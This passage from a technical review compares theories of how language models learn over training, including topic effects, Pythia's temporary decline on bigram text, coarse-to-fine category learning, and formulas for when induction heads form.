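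Cagnetta and colleagues' data threshold is compatible with early learning from distant words. Correlations at long distances need more text to stand out from noise, but the threshold applies to each distance separately. Pooling 100 distances gives 100 times as many examples of a word pair, and if the link is equally strong at all of them, it stands out ten times as clearly. A topical link can therefore become detectable long before the correlation at any single distance does.

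On this reading, the early effect of topic is evidence against theories in which the nearest tokens must come first, but not against theories in which pairwise interactions do. Adding pooled pair statistics and bigrams to the regression would test this reading. If similarity then contributed nothing in early checkpoints, pairwise statistics would be enough to explain the effect. Attention can't be the only mechanism that produces it, because Mamba and RWKV showed the same early correlation, but any running average of past tokens could.

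An older paper, *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018), found instead that a recurrent language model learned parts of speech before topic. It compared the model's internal vectors with those of taggers, networks trained to label such features, and did not examine the model's predictions. Both findings can be true if topic weakly affects predictions almost immediately but takes much longer to organise the internal vectors.

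### Getting worse at simple text

During training, Pythia got worse at predicting bigram text and then recovered. This would not have happened if the model had only added longer patterns to the shorter ones it already had. Belrose and colleagues suggested that forgetting might have caused the decline.

The additive rule from the first section, in which the third token depends on both a and b, shows that forgetting isn't necessary. In text generated from the rule's bigram table, the third token depends on b alone. The table gives the loss on the third token.

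| Predictor | Text that follows the rule | Bigram text |
|---|---|---|
| Uses b only | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits |
| Uses a and b | 0.73 bits | 1.05 bits |

The predictor that has learned the full rule does worse on bigram text than random guessing, which has a loss of 1 bit, because it relies on a token that no longer matters. It has lost no information about b, since its predictions for each value of b still average out to the bigram prediction. The probes showed that Pythia likewise kept its word frequencies.

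The rise is therefore compatible with any theory in which a model later uses more context or higher-order interactions. These theories include the distributional simplicity bias, the layer-based and plateau-based accounts, and the growth of usable context with data. The calculation of the first gradients covers too little of training to include the rise.

The recovery is harder to explain. Belrose and colleagues attribute it to in-context learning, and the experiments on Markov chains show how a network can learn to count pairs within its input. But those networks had no fixed statistics to store, so the theory based on these experiments doesn't describe how a model that has already stored a full set of statistics learns to override them with evidence from the current text.

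The timing gives a rough check. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of training steps before induction heads form:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

where B is the number of sequences per batch and C is the number of tokens per sequence. Pythia used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, which gives about 390 steps. Pythia's loss on bigram text turned down again near step 1,024, so by this estimate the model could copy earlier pairs well before it recovered.

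Copying may even have added to the rise. In real text, a pair of words that has occurred once is more likely to occur again. In text generated from a fixed bigram table, earlier occurrences don't change a pair's probability, so a model that gives repeated pairs a higher probability will do worse. To recover, it also has to respond to evidence that the longer context is useless.

Some grammar scores decline in a similar way. Choshen and colleagues found that GPT-2 did well on some BLiMP sets at first and then got worse. A crude rule solves some of these sets. In one, always preferring "he" or "she" to "himself" or "herself" gives a perfect score, and a model that resembles an n-gram predictor can do this without having learned the grammar.

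Learning simple statistics first might also cause lasting errors. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) proposes that if bigram statistics strongly favour the ungrammatical sentences in a set, a model may keep the wrong expectation after its bigram stage. The hypothesis concerns persistent errors in one OPT model, a transformer trained to predict the next token. The closest parallel among the theories is the in-context counting experiment in which the unigram solution seemed to delay the bigram one.

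### Broad categories before narrow ones

*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) reports that transformers learn "global" patterns before "local" ones. Here the two words refer to the size of a category, not to distance in the text, so the finding is not the reverse of learning short n-grams first.

Their artificial language has four categories of 40 tokens each, M, N, P and Q, which always appear in that order. N, P and Q each split into two halves, and a string's N, P and Q tokens must come from matching halves. P and Q split again into quarters, which must also match. A string therefore has the form M, N₁, P₁₁, Q₁₁ or one of three similar forms. An extra token at the start or end of the string varies the categories' positions.

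The model had one layer, one attention head and vectors of four numbers. It learned the categories from the broadest to the narrowest, and the predictions of another 100 models changed in the same order. At step 15,000, one model's 40 most likely tokens after a string ending in P₁₁ were the 40 Q tokens, with all four quarters mixed together. Thirty of those tokens never follow such a string in the training data.

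High-order interactions can't explain these stages, because the grammar contains none. The P token alone determines the right quarter of Q. Every level is a pairwise link between Q and the token immediately before it, so a bigram table would capture all three.

The levels do differ in strength, as the table shows.

| Category of the Q token | Context tokens that reveal it | Possible fall in loss | Step by which one model had learned it |
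|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 tokens | M, N or P | About 2 bits at most positions | 24,000 |
| Half (20 tokens) | N or P | 2 bits per string | 69,000 |
| Quarter (10 tokens) | P only | 1 bit per string | 134,000 |

The halves are worth 2 bits per string because they help to predict P as well as Q. The quarters help only with Q.

The context also provides more evidence for the broader categories. In the table of P–Q pair frequencies, all three levels have the same singular value, so adjacent pairs alone would not favour any level. But if attention is uniform, M and N also contribute. In a linear approximation that averages the three context tokens evenly, the strengths of the levels for predicting Q, from broadest to narrowest, are in the ratio √3 : √2 : 1. The skip connection gives P extra weight, which narrows these differences without changing their order.

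This agrees with earlier results on linear networks. Saxe and colleagues showed that broader distinctions in hierarchical data have larger singular values, so a linear network with two weight matrices learns them first. In the sentences about organisms that Zhao and Thrampoulidis used, the largest singular value corresponds to the split between plants and animals, and the next largest to the split between mammals and other animals.

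Distance does not seem to matter here. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott also trained models on six orders of the categories, always with Q last, and saw the same sequence each time. This fits an explanation based on strength, because moving P further from Q leaves the gains in the table unchanged. However, they never varied the strengths, so the experiment does not test that explanation. The very small vectors may also have delayed the finest distinctions.

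### Predicting when a stage will happen

Theories predict the loss at each stage better than they predict the stage's timing. Varre et al. and Parley, for example, could predict the heights of plateaus but not how long one would last in a real language model. The derived times depend on the step size, the starting weights, and constants whose values for natural text are unknown. They also depend on the optimiser, as the results for Muon showed.

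Constants from artificial tasks may not carry over to real pretraining either. Yüksel and colleagues point out that standard n-gram models lack the hierarchical abstractions of natural language.

The formula for when induction heads form comes closest to a working forecast. Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with batches of 4 to 512 sequences and contexts of 4 to 2,048 tokens, and also analysed models with up to 7 billion weights. Predicted and observed times correlated at 0.986, and model size made no significant difference. But the formula is a regression on finished runs rather than a result derived from theory, and it leaves out the optimiser and the step size.

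Still, the formula's exponents imply that doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by 23%. The number would halve if training needed a fixed amount of text, as a simple data threshold implies, and would not change if training followed gradient flow with no noise from the batches, so neither explanation is enough by itself.

The formula also fails for the n-gram stages. Michaelov and colleagues trained their models on batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for which the formula gives about 780 steps, twice as many as for Pythia. Yet these models generally reached the n-gram stages in fewer steps than Pythia. Some other difference between the runs, perhaps in the data or the step sizes, must affect those stages more.

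Loss may be a better measure of training progress than step count. When Choshen and colleagues matched two sizes of GPT-2 by how well they predicted text, the models' grammar scores had a correlation above 0.9 throughout training. A theory could also aim to predict the ratio between the times of two stages, since some unknown constants would cancel.

The table sets each account against the five observations.

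| Account | Smooth total loss | Early effect of topic | Worse, then better, on simple text | Broad categories first | Timing of stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistics first | No prediction | Allows it, because second-order statistics include distant pairs | Allows the rise but doesn't explain the recovery | No prediction, because every level is pairwise | No prediction |
| First gradients | Covers too few steps | Predicts it | Covers too few steps | Fits if attention is nearly uniform | First few steps only |
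| Interactions built up by layers | Fits only if many small steps overlap | Allows it, because the links are pairwise | Allows the rise but doesn't explain the recovery | No prediction, because every level is pairwise | No prediction |
| Plateaus near simpler solutions | Fits only if many small steps overlap | No prediction | Allows the rise and explains in-context counting, but not the switch from stored statistics | Fits if stronger directions grow first | How plateau length scales in simple models |
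| Strongest pattern first | Fits if strengths vary widely | Fits if topical links are strong when pooled | No prediction | Fits | Relative times in simple networks |
| Amount of data | Predicts a smooth curve across dataset sizes | Fits only if the model pools distances | Allows the rise but doesn't explain the recovery | No prediction | A minimum amount of text, up to an unknown constant |
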